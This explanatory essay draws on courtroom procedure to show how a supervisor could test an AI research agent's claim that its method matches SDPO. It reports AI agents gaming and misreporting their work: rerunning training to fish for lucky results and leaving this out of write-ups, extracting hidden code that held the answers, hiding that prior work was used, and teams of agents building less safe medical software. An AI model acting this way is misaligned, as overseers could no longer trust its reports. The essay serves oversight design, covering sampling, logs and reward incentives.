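| Let someone reject the claim | Verdict | They can also ask for more runs |

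### A claim that can fail

"As good as SDPO" needs a measure. Epoch used the share of the human method's gain:

share = (new method's score − old method's score) / (SDPO's score − old method's score)

If the old method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, a new method that scores 53.5 achieves a 35% share of SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved this share on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the task's rules, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in this example.

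The supervisor should therefore fix the training time before anyone sees a result. A testable version of the claim is that five new runs, given the same training time as SDPO, will average at least 90% of its gain. She would test the claim "invented" separately by searching the literature, since a method can be good without being new.

An overseer shouldn't let the agent choose the threshold, such as 90%, that its own claim has to meet. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed experiments based on seven recent papers, and each model set the threshold that its own experiments had to pass. This makes a forecast easy to score, but an agent can make itself look successful by picking a threshold it is sure to reach.

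The burden of proof is on the agent, whereas the sub-postmasters had to bear it themselves. How sure the supervisor needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If adopting a useless method would waste $400,000 of computing, and passing up a good one would cost the company $100,000, she should accept the claim only if she is at least 80% sure of it. At 80%, the expected losses are equal (0.2 × $400,000 = 0.8 × $100,000). The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" would suit her only if both mistakes cost the same.

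### What the records can show

When the two agents in Epoch's test, Fable 5 and Sol, struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

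Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will then score about 51.9 on average, so the method will seem to have 19% of SDPO's gain. A reader can't detect this from the best score alone, but could by averaging all 20.

Failed attempts matter even if the agent never repeats a run. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and found about 20 that helped. If each useless change had a 3% chance of looking helpful, 700 useless changes would produce about 21 apparent successes. In this case, the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported that the changes were real and improved the program when he combined them. But someone told only about the 20 successes would have had no reason to ask for that check.

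The supervisor also needs the code, because it may not do what the write-up describes. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents attempt four research projects from start to finish, and three projects failed. One recurring problem was that the implementation drifted from the original plan. An agent may also get its score by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

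In a lawsuit, each side depends on its opponent to hand over the right documents. A company can avoid depending on its AI agent in this way by having its own systems record every run as the agent works, in a record the agent can't edit. In a test of research agents, the AI company Prime Intellect went further and published the agents' notes, a record of every run, and the software that ran them.

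### Questions and a repeat run

The supervisor can now question several copies of the agent, each in a separate conversation. She gives them the code and logs but not the write-up, and asks which published method the agent's method most resembles and how much of the gain would remain without its main new part. In Epoch's test, both write-ups described their mechanisms in detail although the mechanisms did little. If the copies expect the gain to remain without the new part, she has a reason to run the experiment without it.

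An overseer probably doesn't need to question the copy of the AI system that did the work. Kanke found that agents' forecasts about their own experiments were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had only the original paper and the written plans. Unlike an eyewitness, who has seen something nobody else in the courtroom saw, an agent whose work is fully on record may have little private knowledge to reveal.

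An overseer can also use records to impeach a claim. Epoch later gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but the records showed that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". The search is good evidence against the claim that the method was new, but it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

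Next, someone other than the agent repeats the decisive run. They should train five times, for the same length of time, with each of four methods: the old method, SDPO, the new method, and the new method without its main new part. If single runs vary by one point, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 0.6. A method with 90% of SDPO's gain should beat the old one by nine points, so five runs are plenty. Smaller differences need more runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* scored each agent's way of training a small image classifier by running it 200 times, which is practical only when training is quick.

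The overseer also needs to rerun the old method, because its published score may not hold up. Prime Intellect's agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method's accepted score on the public leaderboard was 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter checks. An agent that reached 3,270 would have beaten the rerun score but not the published one.

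An AI agent may not be able to repeat the run reliably. Fable 5 couldn't match the original SDPO result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60, but an agent implements SDPO badly and gets only 54. A new method that scores 53.5 would then seem to achieve 88% of SDPO's gain, when the true figure is 35%. Whoever repeats the run should therefore first show that they can reproduce the published result.

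### Missing records and the verdict

The logs of some runs may be missing. In American federal civil cases, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that a party intended to keep them from the other side. A supervisor doesn't have to determine what the agent intended. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from agents' inflated scores even though they could not tell whether the inflation came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

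How much a gap in the records should count against a claim depends on how often honest work has such gaps. Suppose records are missing for 5% of sound claims and 30% of overstated ones. If the supervisor first thought the claim equally likely to be sound or overstated, she should now give it a one in seven chance of being sound (0.05 / 0.35). If instead a faulty disk loses records equally often in both cases, the gap should not change her estimate. The agent still loses if the remaining evidence falls short of the 80% she requires.

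The supervisor can easily reject the claim on Epoch's figures, because 15% and 2% are far below 90%. The supervisor could still accept the smaller claim that Sol's method improves slightly on the old one, although even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

The person who gives the verdict should understand the work and have no stake in it, but such a person is hard to find in a narrow field. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project that had agents work on the research questions of existing papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Those authors probably know the questions better than anyone, but they may not want a machine to match their work. Fixing the grading threshold in advance would leave less room for that bias.

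### Could a team of agents run the procedure?

No supervisor has time to do all this often, so she might give the job to a team of agents that check each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution. They asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

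Some models chose much less safely in a team of nine than alone. The team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and only about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked well with three of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable fix.

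The main reason seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, and the link was weaker in a second task. The study also covered only Claude models, and its agents were building software rather than testing a claim.

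Still, the same failure could happen here. One agent could approve the code, another the statistics, and a third could find no earlier paper, without any of them checking whether the method is as good as SDPO. The supervisor should make one person or agent responsible for the whole claim, with the authority to demand more runs and to stop the company from using the method.

Whether an AI agent can do the judging depends on what is left to judge. A repeat run settles most of the claim about SDPO, but the supervisor still has to judge whether the method is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models were close to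 the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it's hard to rank the models. The right answers are also only preferences. Researchers' estimated agreement was just 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no such chance to discuss, which might explain part of the gap. But Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a wide difference in scores, which should have made the choice easier, and the models still did poorly.

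Models do better when they can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with public benchmarks to score each method. The best methods worked. So an agent could reasonably manage the repeat runs in this procedure, while a person sets the threshold and decides whether to adopt the method.

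Judges instruct jurors on the burden of proof, and a model judge's strictness can also depend on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized 5.4% of unsound research proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with a more aggressive one. The aggressive prompt also led it to reject about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had accepted with the standard prompt. A supervisor should try several prompts on proposals of known quality before relying on the model's verdicts.

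### Where the comparison breaks

Agreement among ten copies of a model is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten witnesses who were kept apart, because the witnesses are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions of some kind wrong, and every copy gives the same wrong answer to three quarters of those. Ten copies will then agree on a wrong answer at least 15% of the time, and so will a thousand. A different model may share fewer of the errors. Rerunning the work behind the claim is better still, because the result doesn't depend on any model's answer.

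AI systems also make far too many claims for overseers to put each one on trial. Elliot Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that there could soon be nearly 2 billion AI agents, on an upper estimate that assumes they run on cheap models. Courts don't try every case either, because most defendants choose to plead guilty, but an agent's claim usually takes effect without anyone deciding whether to contest it.

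Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 research claims a month, 5% of them overstated, and the staff can put 100 claims through the full procedure. If they choose the 100 at random and every trial gives the right verdict, they will find about 5 of the 500 overstated claims. A random sample also helps them estimate how common overstatement is. If the trials found no overstated claims, the staff could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the claims were overstated, which could still mean 300 a month. If trials miss a fifth of overstated claims, that limit rises to about 3.7%.

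To catch more overstated claims, the staff could first run a quick check on every claim, such as asking related questions and looking for contradictions. If the check flags 20% of overstated claims and 5% of sound ones, it will flag 100 overstated claims and 475 sound ones. In 100 full trials of flagged claims, the staff would then find about 17 overstated ones instead of 5. But the check will miss 400 overstated claims, and the staff will never find those if they try only flagged claims.

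A sensible plan might divide the trials among the 40 claims that matter most (such as any that will decide a large training run), 30 flagged claims, and 30 chosen at random from the rest. The estimate would be worse, because even if all 30 random claims were sound, the staff could conclude only that fewer than about 10% of the rest are overstated.

Sampling also affects how honest the agents become. A witness who lies under oath risks prison, and that may keep her honest even if nobody checks her story. An agent in the middle of a task faces nothing like this, but its developer can use the verdicts to train later versions. Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for a claim of success that stands and 0.2 for honestly reporting failure. If the staff try 10% of claims and catch 80% of the overstated ones they try, an agent that overstates its results has an 8% chance of getting caught.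 With a penalty of k for getting caught, its average reward is

0.92 − 0.08 × k

Agents get more reward for overstating than for honesty unless the penalty, k, is more than 9. If the reward for honestly reporting a failure were 0.6, a penalty of 4 would be enough. Developers should therefore reward agents for honestly reporting failed experiments, especially if they can check only a few claims. A very large penalty could backfire by teaching agents to avoid claiming real successes, or to overstate only in ways that the procedure doesn't catch.
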